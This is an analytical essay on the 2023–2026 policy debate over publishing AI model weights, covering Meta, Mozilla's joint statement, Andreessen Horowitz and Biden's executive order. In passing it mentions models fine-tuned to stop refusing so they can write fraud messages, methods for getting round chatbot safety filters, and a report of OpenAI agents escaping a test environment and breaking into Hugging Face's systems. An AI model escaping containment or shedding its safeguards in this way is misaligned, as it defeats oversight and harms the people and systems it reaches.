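On 1 November LeCun posted that regulating the deployment of products was fine, and that it was necessary for life-critical uses such as driving assistance. He opposed regulating research and development, particularly with "arbitrary limits on computation levels", which he thought would quickly become outdated. He gave the example of an export control on computers above a set speed, a limit that Sony's PlayStation 2 games console exceeded when it came out in 2000.

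Ng made the same distinction between a technology, such as a foundation model, and its applications, such as a chat website built on the model or a medical device that uses it to talk to patients. He wanted good rules for applications but thought that regulating the underlying models would slow progress for no good reason.

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer patients' questions about their medicines and sells the result to hospitals. Under this policy, a health regulator would test the finished device, require evidence that its answers were safe, and order it off the market if patients came to harm. The company would face the same tests if it had built the device on GPT-4. Neither Meta nor OpenAI would need permission to train a model, and a student who published one would have no obligations to the regulator. The policy has the merit of putting the strictest rules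 where mistakes do the most harm and giving the work to officials who already understand medicine.

Suppose a man downloads the same model, trains it to stop refusing, and runs it at home to write thousands of messages posing as a son begging a parent for money. He has put no product on the market, so no regulator examines anything. Fraud is already a crime, but the police can act only after he has defrauded people, and only if they find him. The developer could have made the scheme harder by keeping the weights private, but the policy doesn't require the developer to do anything.

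Ng accepted that people would misuse open models. He compared AI with electricity, whose benefits far exceed its harms, and thought slowing AI down would sacrifice too much. The comparison supports developing AI in general, but it doesn't settle whether a company should publish the weights of a particular model after testers have found that it can do something dangerous.

Meta's official position was also less strict than this. In September, LeCun had welcomed standards for red teaming, which could apply to a model before anyone built a product with it. That would be regulating the technology, in Ng's sense.

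### The AI Alliance and Meta's lobbying

On 5 December, five weeks after President Biden signed the executive order, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance. O'Brien listed Dell, Sony, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and several universities and start-ups among the members. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft already had their own group, the Frontier Model Forum. Chris Padilla, who led IBM's government affairs team, made a complaint to reporters similar to the one LeCun had made on X. He called the fears about open source "a classic regulatory capture approach" and accused Microsoft of having used it for decades to protect Windows and Office.

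The members had commercial interests too. Dell, AMD and Intel sell the computers and chips that people need to run models themselves. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want to make its models a standard that other companies build on, as Google did with its Android phone software, and then earn money from services. This doesn't show that LeCun was speaking for his employer. After leaving Meta, he made much the same case at the United Nations in 2026, comparing limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press. At the time, he was also working with the AI Alliance on a plan for many countries to train an open model together.

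LeCun had accused other companies of massive lobbying, but Meta, his employer, spent more than any of them in 2023. It spent $19.3 million lobbying the federal government, up slightly from $19 million in 2022, according to Axios' (2024) review of disclosure records. Issue One's *Social Media Platforms Assemble Influence Army in D.C* (2024) gave the same total and counted 71 lobbyists, about one for every eight members of Congress. In Axios' figures, Google spent $12 million, Microsoft $9 million, and OpenAI, which first registered to lobby that year, $260,000.

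Very little of Meta's lobbying money can be tied to AI, however. Companies do not have to report how much they spend on each subject, as Transformer's *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army* (2024) explained. Meta was also lobbying on children's online safety, privacy and competition, and its total spending hardly changed in the year that AI became a major issue in Congress.

The filings of Meta's outside lobbying firms give a rough idea of how much of their work concerned AI. ProPublica's records show that one firm, Jeffries Strategies, earned $45,000 a quarter from Meta throughout 2023. The firm did not mention AI in the first quarter. From the second quarter, it included "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence" in a long list of topics, alongside online advertising, encryption and human trafficking. For another group of lobbyists, ProPublica's *Lobbying by Meta Platforms, Inc* lists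 14 bills and resolutions. Two were about AI, one expressing support for Congress focusing on AI and the other the AI Labeling Act.

Transformer found that Meta had no outside lobbyists working on AI in the first quarter of 2023. In the first quarter of 2024, Meta paid $315,000 to firms that listed AI among their subjects, about 4% of the $7.6 million it spent on lobbying that quarter. That figure overstates the firms' work on AI, because they also lobbied on other subjects. Most of the rest, about $6.7 million, went to Meta's own lobbying operation, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of that concerned AI. The filings also omit what the lobbyists argued, so they don't show whether Meta was paying people to oppose licensing or defend open weights. Meta's lobbying spending rose from $4.7 million in the last quarter of 2023 to $6.5 million in the last quarter of 2025. Axios' *Meta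 outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) found that the bills Meta lobbied on in that later quarter covered subjects including AI regulation and exports of AI chips.

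## The Mozilla joint statement: openness as a route to safety

Within days of his exchange with Tegmark, LeCun signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The statement is about a page long, much calmer than the exchange, and accuses nobody of lobbying. Its main claim, which LeCun had already made to the Senate, is that letting outsiders examine AI models makes them safer. Unlike LeCun, most of the named signatories did not work for companies that publish models, and some were well-known critics of large technology companies.

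### Organisers, timing and signatures

Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, drafted the statement with his colleague Ayah Bdeir and Camille François of Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics (IGP). Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* places this in October 2023, on the eve of the Bletchley summit. The summit opened on 1 November, so the statement probably came out on 31 October, the day after President Biden signed the executive order.

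The organisers chose the moment because Rishi Sunak's government had planned the summit around the dangers of the most advanced models, including the possibility of humans losing control of them. Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit*, written after a later summit in 2025, says that people at Bletchley treated open-source AI as a risk. Ministers and company executives were about to discuss AI safety, and the statement gave them a different account of what would make AI safe.

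Most of the signatures came in the first week. About 70 people signed the statement at its launch, distilINFO reported. *A Third Way on AI* (2023), a Mozilla essay by Surman and François, put the number above 1,500 a week later. *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety* (François, Bdeir and Péran, 2024) put it above 1,800, and a copy of the statement's page from December 2025 showed 1,821.

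Mozilla had a stake in the outcome. Surman chaired the board of Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's new AI research lab, according to a biographical note to a Fortune commentary by Surman and Draief (2023). The statement's page printed 82 names and linked to the rest. Eight of the 82 gave a Mozilla affiliation. A ninth, Moez Draief, gave no affiliation but was Mozilla.ai's incoming managing director, according to the Fortune note. In September 2026, Mozilla agreed to offer a model inside Firefox from Mistral, whose staff had also signed the statement (Downes 2026, *Mozilla and Mistral*).

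### The text, claim by claim

The signatories begin by asking for openness, transparency and broad access to AI, and call this "a global priority". The Center for AI Safety had used the same phrase in May about preventing extinction.

The signatories concede that openly available models are risky, since criminals can abuse them and unskilled developers can deploy them badly. They reply that this is also true of closed models. They are right, as the senators had acknowledged in their letter to Meta, but it doesn't follow that the risks are equal. The signatories also don't address what a developer can do once the abuse has begun.

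They add that public access and scrutiny make technology "safer, not more dangerous", something they say people have seen repeatedly. They offer no examples.

The signatories are harshest about the idea that tight, proprietary control of foundation models is the only way to protect people from "society-scale harm", which they call "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The word "only" makes their criticism easy to agree with. Seger et al. and Anderljung et al. wanted to restrict only some highly capable models, so neither group held the view the statement condemns. However, a minister reading quickly could easily have taken the criticism as a rejection of any limit on publishing models.

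The statement's closest reference to extinction is "society-scale harm," a phrase that could cover human extinction but could equally mean an election ruined by disinformation. Both people who dismissed the extinction warnings and people who took them seriously could therefore sign it.

The signatories warn that rushing into "the wrong kind" of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition and innovation. They say history shows this, again without an example, and they do not describe the wrong kind. They most likely mean licensing, given what Surman wrote a week later. They do not reject all regulation, and one of the statement's aims depends on regulators.

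The signatories wanted investment in a range of approaches, "from open source to open science", for three purposes. Independent researchers could study what AI can do and what harm it causes. The public could hold developers to account, and regulators would get tools to monitor large AI systems. New companies "focused on creating responsible AI" would find it easier to enter the market. This last aim is mainly economic. It helps safety only if the newcomers are responsible, and irresponsible developers can get published weights just as easily.

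The statement names no bill, company or government, and it does not mention licensing or use the word "weights". The signatories acknowledge that they differ on how developers should manage and release open-source AI. The statement does not settle whether a minister should let a company publish a model that would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and two of its signatories might well give the minister opposite advice.

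The signatories also disagreed about what "open" meant. They wrote that this debate should not slow anyone down, but the organisers soon had to take it up. In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and campaigners to work on a definition. The resulting framework, whose contributors included Surman, François and LeCun, did not appear in a journal until 2026. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* explains that openness in the framework is a matter of degree, so a developer might publish a model's weights but not its data.

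### What different signatories could want

Of the signatories, company staff had the clearest stake in the outcome. They included LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta, Arthur Mensch and two colleagues from Mistral, Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz. If governments had required a licence to publish a powerful model, Meta and Mistral might have had to change how they released their products, and Hugging Face would have had fewer models to host. These signatories could read "lowering the barriers to entry" as a request that governments let them continue their work as before.

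They still accepted some oversight. At the summit, Meta and other large American companies signed a non-binding agreement to let governments test models for safety risks before release, according to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) also lists Mistral among the companies that supported working with governments on testing.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League came from organisations that criticise the power of large technology companies and the biases in their products. An auditor with a copy of a model can check, without the developer's permission, whether it treats Black and white job applicants differently. The words "public scrutiny and accountability" were the important part of the statement for people who wanted such checks.

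Critics of this kind generally wanted more regulation, and AI Now had joined other groups in calling for rules to protect the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) records the same demand from civil-society organisations at Bletchley, which asked governments to regulate well-established harms instead of concentrating narrowly on "frontier" models. Someone with those priorities could sign the joint statement to draw attention away from distant catastrophes, without caring much whether Meta remained free to publish its next model.

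Digital-rights groups had other reasons to support openness. The signatories included Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Brett Solomon of Access Now and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology. Running a model at home protects privacy, and groups that defend free expression online have reason to be wary of a rule that requires permission to publish a file. In March 2024, Givens's organisation joined Mozilla in urging the Commerce Department to value openness (Mozilla, 2024).

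Academics such as Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Shayne Longpre of MIT may have wanted models they could study, since few universities can afford to train a large one. Academics were divided, however. Irina Rish and Blake Richards of Mila, the Quebec institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, signed the joint statement, while Bengio had signed the extinction statement.

The two serving ministers, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan, had national interests to consider, which for France included promoting Mistral. A government that relies on a foreign company's closed model can lose access if the company changes its terms or the company's home government intervenes. The joint statement does not make this argument about dependence, but Mozilla did later, in a letter it coordinated from more than 40 organisations to European leaders. Open Future's *Open letter calls for EU to use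 open source AI* describes open-source AI as a way for Europe to build its "digital sovereignty" instead of buying it.

The range of signatories is good evidence that Meta was not simply using Mozilla to present its own views, but weaker evidence that the signatories agreed about policy. Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative signed the same statement as Meta's Yann LeCun, although the Initiative had told Meta that Llama 2 was not open source.

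### What Surman and François wanted

In their own essay of 7 November, Surman and François named the threat that the joint statement had left out, writing that some people "use the fear of existential risk" to propose rules that would shut down open-source AI, a complaint close to LeCun's. They also criticised the summit for relying on companies to regulate themselves and for its "nods" towards licensing large language models. They quoted Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, who thought licensing would increase concentration and might worsen the risks of AI.

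Their "third way" between unlimited optimism and existential fear consisted of regulation, competition policy and open source. They wanted rules that would hold companies accountable for harm, and they wanted governments to act early against monopolies because Google, Amazon and Microsoft had already invested in the leading AI start-ups. They welcomed the executive order, particularly its instruction to the Commerce Department to ask about both the risks and the benefits of open weights. They admitted that companies could misuse open source to gain still more power.

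In their essay, Surman and François also went further than the joint statement, writing that proprietary technologies are "just as likely to be abused" as open ones. They again appealed to the history of the internet and gave no figures. Even if they were right about how often abuse happens, a government would also want to know how much damage the abuse does and whether anyone can stop it.

The next day, Surman submitted *AI Insight Forum* (2023) as written evidence to a Senate forum on privacy and liability. He began with the heading "Regulation is necessary", but he objected to a restrictive licensing regime, which he said would turn a few dominant companies into gatekeepers and harm small firms and open-source developers. The submission links to Altman's Senate testimony and to the July paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The criticism is less than fair to the paper, which suggested an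 exemption for smaller models that would have covered most, if not all, of the developers Surman was worried about.

Surman thought every project, open or closed, should meet minimum standards for responsible release, and he did not want to exempt small companies or open-source developers from binding rules. After the summit, Mozilla started a petition calling for "more binding rules" instead of "lofty declarations".

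Surman also disagreed with LeCun and Ng, who had both signed the joint statement and wanted governments to regulate applications but not the underlying models. He told the senators to be sceptical of that idea. He asked them to imagine that a company takes a model from a leading AI lab, fine-tunes it to support people with mental health problems, and puts it online, where it gives a user harmful advice. The company may be at fault for using the model in such a sensitive setting. But if the advice came from the model's tendency to make things up, the lab is probably better placed to fix the problem. Surman wanted liability to fall on whoever could best prevent the harm, sometimes the model's developer.

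This would be awkward for anyone who publishes weights, because thousands of strangers may build on them. Surman therefore asked for proportionate treatment, so that fear of lawsuits would not paralyse public-interest projects. He distinguished a small non-profit research group from a large technology company that releases open models "as part of its broader business strategy". He named no company, but the description fits Meta. He also warned that many were using talk of openness "as a facade" for their own interests. The joint statement, which he organised, gave no sign that he held this view of some of its supporters.

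### Open-source software as a precedent

The joint statement gives no examples of scrutiny making technology safer, but its organisers had open-source software in mind. It had helped make the internet "safer and more robust", according to Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*. Microsoft was close to monopolising web browsers in the late 1990s, and *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, by Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, credited Mozilla's Firefox with raising privacy and security standards across the industry.

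Firefox may have made web browsing safer by forcing Microsoft to compete and by letting strangers find mistakes in its public code. Open models may well increase competition too. But the claim that scrutiny makes them safer depends on whether strangers can find flaws in AI models as they can in public code, and the two are only partly alike.

Source code is a list of instructions that people wrote and other people can read. Suppose a browser copies a password into a space in memory without first checking that it fits. A programmer reading the code can point to the faulty line, explain how an attacker could exploit it, and add the missing check. Other programmers can read and test the correction. An automatic update then removes the flaw from millions of computers.

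The files of the largest Llama 2 model contain 70 billion numbers. No person wrote them, and no single line makes the model invent medical advice. A tester can observe that it does so without knowing why. Surman acknowledged this difficulty to the Senate, writing that tracing harms to their root causes would require technical advances for transformers, the type of model used for language. Publishing weights did not supply those advances, but it let more people work on them.

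Outsiders can still learn more from weights than from a company's website. They can test the model as often as they like, and the developer cannot change it halfway through a study. In Surman's mental-health example, an investigator with both the lab's weights and the company's altered version could put the same questions to each and see whether the harmful advice began with the lab's model or with the company's changes. That comparison would help a court even if nobody could explain the weights.

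Surman also cited a real case in which researchers used open models to develop a method of testing safety filters, which exposed weaknesses in popular closed chatbots. He presented this as a benefit of openness, and it was one, because the companies learned about the problem. But a criminal could use the same method to get round the filters. Publicising a flaw in ordinary software carries a similar danger, but a reliable patch soon removes it, whereas patches for language models are less reliable.

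The comparison would be closer if models were more completely open. If a developer also published its training data, researchers could look for the source of a bias. Developers of leading models rarely do this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Surman and François wrote that open source had already caught critical bugs in tools for AI development. The version on Mozilla's blog links to a report about ShellTorch, a set of flaws that could let attackers run their own code on AI servers. Those flaws were in ordinary software around the models, and programmers could find and fix them in the usual way. That is a good reason to publish such software, but it shows little about publishing model weights.

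The precedent is weakest on repair. Someone running a vulnerable browser normally wants the patch, because they are the one an attacker would rob. A hospital using a faulty open model is in the same position and will probably install a better version. But a fraudster whose model writes convincing begging messages benefits from that fault and will keep the old copy.

The *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, a later letter that Mozilla helped to organise, distinguishes giving developers the tools to use AI safely from preventing malicious people from misusing it. Its 30 signatories, economists and other experts, judged open source generally helpful for the first but wrote that there was "vigorous debate" about the second. Karim Lakhani of Harvard and Andrea Renda, a European policy researcher, signed both this letter and the joint statement. The economists' wording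 is more accurate than the joint statement's, because the claim that scrutiny makes technology safer applies mainly to users who want a safe product.

The economists also compared open-source AI with encryption, which politicians had once feared would help criminals communicate. They argued that the economic benefits of encryption had far outweighed the harm. Encryption is a better precedent for misuse, since criminals do use it and nobody can withdraw it. However, it supports accepting a risk for the sake of larger benefits, not the claim that openness reduces the risk.

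By 2026, some of the organisations whose staff had signed in 2023 were more open about the risks of open weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to American policymakers, carries the names of Mozilla, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. They admitted that open weights pose "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still appealed to the example of open-source software, but more cautiously, writing that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models.

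They also argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. For example, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment that month and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and closed American models could not help the company assess and contain the damage. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Columbia IGP described. The company benefited from having a model it could run itself, but the case does not show that public scrutiny had made that model safe, and an attacker could have downloaded it too.

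Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), answered the objection about recalling weights in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* He argued that a company that closes accounts can cut off only its own customers, and that the people safety advocates fear were never customers. He added that a government had no single way to shut off the two million open models on Hugging Face, many of which could run on a laptop.

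This is persuasive about abilities that open models already have, but less so about new ones. If only a closed model can do something dangerous, a criminal has to become a customer, deceive one or steal the weights, and the company can make each harder. Mozilla estimated that open models trailed closed ones by a little over four months on long software tasks. If the gap is similar for dangerous abilities, keeping the best models closed would give defenders about four months, enough time to fix many software flaws but probably too little to change how every DNA supplier screens its orders.

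## Andreessen Horowitz: leave open source unregulated

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wanted the government not to regulate open-source AI, whereas Surman wanted every AI project, open or closed, to meet minimum standards. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, argued to senators in the *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that public scrutiny kept open-source code safe and so made "overbearing regulations unnecessary".

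The firm was making its case before President Biden signed the executive order. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Marc Andreessen, who founded the firm with Ben Horowitz, among the speakers. The forum, on 24 October, was about innovation. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, hosted it with three other senators.

In early November, days after President Biden signed the order, the firm sent him a letter objecting to parts of it. Andreessen and LeCun signed the letter, along with the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack. The Press Herald also named as signatories Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Amjad Masad of the software company Replit, and Tobi Lütke of Shopify, who had tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". The firm then sent written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into language models. On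 6 December, Casado submitted his statement to a Senate forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios".

### Competition, universities and China

Casado warned senators that "incumbent behemoths" would exploit a licensing system and push start-ups aside. He said a few corporations could then use their control of AI to manipulate the public or even revise history. LeCun had made much the same argument, but Casado also objected to lighter rules. He told the Press Herald that just having to report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop.

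For the largest models, that cost would have been small compared with the cost of training. The order required reports on training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, which Anderljung and colleagues had estimated would cost roughly $100 million or more. Proving that a model is safe would cost far more than reporting on it, and the signatories of the letter thought that requiring such proof would leave AI to a handful of large companies.

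The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears that AI could cause human extinction, replied to them in *AI 37 Moving Too Fast*. If only the largest companies could meet a safety requirement, he wrote, nobody else could afford to show that their models were safe. The government would have to let small companies release models that might be dangerous, leave such models to the large companies, or stop everyone from building them. He thought the choice was easy for models as weak as Llama 2 but would become hard if a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

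The firm was more persuasive about universities, which could do little research on large language models without open ones. It told the Lords in *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* that open source lets academics experiment without commercial licences. This is a good reason to keep models like Llama 2 available, but it does not require a government to exempt every future model from safety rules.

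Casado also argued that heavy regulation would help China. He said that if American progress slowed, the United States might fall behind in cybersecurity, intelligence and warfare, and China might set the world's norms for AI. The firm gave the Lords almost the same text, replacing "U.S." with "U.K." in several places but leaving in the claim that "America's AI leadership is crucial". It told senators that the American economy could benefit disproportionately from AI only if companies in the United States developed it, and told the Lords the same about Britain.

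By 2026 the firm was worried about China's success with open models in particular. Its *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* cites a study in which the firm and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, found that Chinese open models accounted for as much as 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. The United States had not restricted the publication of weights in the meantime, so rules of the kind Casado feared cannot explain China's gains. The figures do support another argument against restrictions, that people who could not get an American open model would use a Chinese one.

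### The letter's objections to the executive order

The signatories of the letter to President Biden thought his executive order on AI defined "dual-use foundation model" so broadly that it would cover small companies' models. They also feared undue restrictions on open-source AI, which American policy had long supported. *Tensions Between Transparency & Security in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the security research organisation The Soufan Center, described them as asking the president to reverse the parts of the order that seemed to reflect scepticism about openness.

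Mowshowitz thought the letter was much better than what Andreessen and LeCun had written before, and he agreed that the order's definition of AI itself was poor. But the signatories had not said which part of the "dual-use" definition was too broad or proposed another. The definition covered models that could make it substantially easier to build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Mowshowitz asked which of these a small company should be free to release without precautions.

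The definition was vague enough to worry a start-up. The largest Llama 2 model was big enough to qualify, and nobody could say exactly when a model could "easily" be modified to do something dangerous. But the order's requirements for developers were much narrower. Narayanan, who had signed Mozilla's joint statement, looked at them with Kapoor and Bommasani in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, the day after the order was signed. They found no licensing and no new liability for developers. Every open model then available fell well below the reporting threshold, and a company that only fine-tuned one would have had nothing to report.

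The order required developers above the threshold to tell the government about their safety tests, but Mowshowitz read it as not requiring them to run any. He joked that Meta could comply by sending an email asking what safety tests were.

The Soufan Center wrote that the order required developers to protect their weights, which would effectively have stopped them from publishing the most powerful models. But elsewhere in the same briefing, it correctly said that developers only had to report what they did to secure the weights. A developer could apparently have reported that it intended to publish them.

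The signatories therefore exaggerated the danger if they meant that the order would immediately restrict small companies or open models. They had better grounds for worrying about later restrictions, because the Commerce Department could change the threshold. Narayanan and colleagues also thought the reporting system might lead to licensing, though on balance they considered the order good news for supporters of openness.

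Andreessen Horowitz misdescribed a proposed rule again in 2024, when it campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The firm said developers would have to prove that nobody could use their models for certain kinds of harm. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full certainty.

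### The "black box" claim

People call a language model a black box because its developers can inspect every weight and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Casado told senators that thousands or even millions of people examine each line of open-source code for flaws, but nobody can check a model's weights that way.

The firm answered that the problem no longer existed. The signatories told President Biden that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models". The firm repeated the sentence in its evidence to the Lords. Casado made the same claim in slightly different words in a statement to the Senate, where he also asked for decisions about AI to rest on "factual, data-driven analysis".

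The claim was false. Lovely reported that Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, called it "massively against the scientific consensus" and said almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was wrong. In February 2024, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced in Scene Wiki's *A16Z*, suggested that the firm either did not understand the basics of a field it was investing in or was committing perjury.

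Carmack explained that he "hadn't proofread" the letter, and said the statement was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado also admitted under questioning that it was untrue. Both admissions appear in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no attempt by the firm or any signatory to correct the record with either government.

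Lovely added that the letter was still pinned to the top of Casado's Twitter profile months after his retraction. Lovely called the claim a lie, but the admissions do not show that anyone at the firm knew it was false when making it. They are equally consistent with carelessness, which would still be a serious failing in a technical claim that the firm put before two governments. It is also hard to see how LeCun, who had spent his career on neural networks, could have read the sentence and agreed with it.

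Researchers have since made progress. In 2024 Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated why a small Llama model answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers had already recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each part of the model, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model to compare the two numbers, some of the most active parts were associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:9. The model answered correctly after the researchers suppressed those parts.

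Transluce could do this because Meta had published the model's weights, so the work supports what Andreessen Horowitz said about open models and research. It also shows that researchers were still far from solving the black box problem a year after the letter. A skilled team needed new methods to explain one mistake in an 8-billion-parameter model. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that a similar mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

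In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted OpenAI's researchers as saying they still could not explain, in terms people could understand, why a model produced particular outputs. On 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving from trying to fully explain neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic was already using such tools to monitor its models, but they were not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

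The firm's security argument is weaker without the claim, because reading an open model's weights does not let outsiders certify that the model has no hidden faults.

### Ben Horowitz in Washington, and the firm's financial interest

In early 2024 Ben Horowitz visited Washington to meet lawmakers and White House officials. He told Axios that parts of President Biden's executive order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". He also said, "Shame on us for not being in the conversation enough in the first round". Andreessen had spoken to senators six days before Biden signed the order, when officials had presumably already written most of it.

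Horowitz did not show that any company had captured the order. A Politico profile that Mowshowitz discussed described Bruce Reed, the White House aide in charge of AI policy, as deeply worried about the power of large technology companies. Rules written by critics of large companies can still help those companies, as Mowshowitz acknowledged, but that would be a mistake by officials rather than capture.

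Horowitz argued more convincingly that a computing threshold for deciding which companies must report would be too difficult to enforce. Narayanan and colleagues similarly doubted that any criterion set in advance could predict how risky a particular model would be.

He also proposed verifying that content is authentic with a digital key that thousands of validators would check, so that nobody had to trust one company or administration. This resembles a blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in which his firm says it has invested $8 billion, according to an Astral Codex Ten post in Scene Wiki's collection. The proposal would not address the misuse of open models for hacking or biological weapons.

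Andreessen Horowitz also had a direct financial interest in open-source AI. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), the firm called itself "a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers", and it profits when those companies grow. Start-ups that build on a free model do not have to pay OpenAI or Google for access to theirs, and the firm said in a Wall Street Journal op-ed that it had met thousands of start-ups building on open-source language models. Restrictions on publishing weights would have raised their costs and could have reduced the value of the firm's investments. The firm had also been an early investor in Facebook, now Meta.

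Horowitz told Axios that the firm would start making political donations, but gave no details. In 2025 the firm put $50 million into Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who want to regulate AI, according to another post in Scene Wiki's collection. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the same amount. Microsoft, which critics had accused of wanting rules to keep out competitors, also signed the July 2026 letter on open weights that Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla supported, according to AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* (2026).

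## How the US executive order treated open weights, and whether the appeals shaped it

In section 4.6 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights and report back to him. The section takes up fewer than 300 of the order's roughly 20,000 words. In it, he neither restricted the publication of weights nor ruled out doing so. Ben Horowitz saw regulatory capture in the order, while other opponents of licensing welcomed it. The text better supports those who welcomed it, though the order as a whole left more room for later restrictions than section 4.6 alone suggests.

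### Which developers had to report

The rules for developers apply to dual-use foundation models. Section 3(k), which defines these models, lists dangers such as help with weapons of mass destruction only as examples, so a model could qualify because of another serious risk.

Under the definition's last sentence, a model qualified even if its developer had tried to stop users from reaching its dangerous abilities. A closed chatbot that refused to explain how to grow a pathogen would still meet the definition if it could explain this well once someone got round the refusal. The definition therefore covered open and closed models on the same terms, although closed developers claim safeguards that users cannot easily remove as one of their main advantages.

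Section 4.2 contains the reporting rules. Biden based them on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or had shown an intention to. Each company had to describe its training plans and how it protected the training from attack, state who owned and held the weights and how it secured them, and hand over the results of its red-team tests.

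The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until then, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find software flaws, or copy itself.

Readers of the order disagreed about whether it required companies to run tests. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* reported that companies had to run them and share the results before releasing a model. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that the administration was making sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests". Mowshowitz had read the order as requiring only reports, and the wording supported his reading until the guidance came out. Section 4.2 also doesn't require companies to wait for approval, and Heath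 (2023) pointed out in *What's in Biden's order — and what's not* that it was unclear what the government could do if it disliked a company's results.

### Llama 2 and the reporting threshold

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was provisional and applied only until the Commerce Department decided which models were large enough to be covered. Training the largest Llama 2 model took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold was about 120 times higher. Meta could have reached it with ten times as many parameters and twelve times as much data, or by training a model of the same size on about 240 trillion tokens. The Llama 2 figure is a rule-of-thumb estimate, but it would have to be too low by a factor of more than 100 for the model to have reached the threshold. Platformer reported that GPT-4 was also below the threshold, so the rules were aimed at the next generation of models, regardless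 of who made them.

The order set a much lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Llama 2's training used about eight times that amount, but the lower threshold did not apply because its data were ordinary online text. A start-up that trained a model on genomes, however, could have had to report at a thousandth of the computing that triggered reporting for a language model. This was the strictest part of the reporting rules, and it applied to a field where scientists often share their models.

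The rule about models named only companies, while a neighbouring rule about large computing clusters also named individuals and other organisations, so the difference looks deliberate. A university that trained a very large model and published it would apparently have had to report its computers but not the model. The cluster rule began at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that speed could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, though real training runs are slower.

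Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a large model. He relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as he explained in a message to Congress (Biden, 2023). The proposal would have done little about open weights, because a foreign group could download an American model and fine-tune it on its own machines without renting from a cloud company.

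### Two studies, one of which could lead to restrictions

Section 4.6 of the order says that open weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and it cites the removal of safeguards as one such risk. Biden gave the head of NTIA 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to study the matter. The agency was to ask companies, academics, civil society and others about the dangers of fine-tuning, the benefits for research (including safety research), and the voluntary, regulatory or international measures that might manage both. It would then send the president a report with "policy and regulatory recommendations". The wording favours neither side and treats regulation as a possible result.

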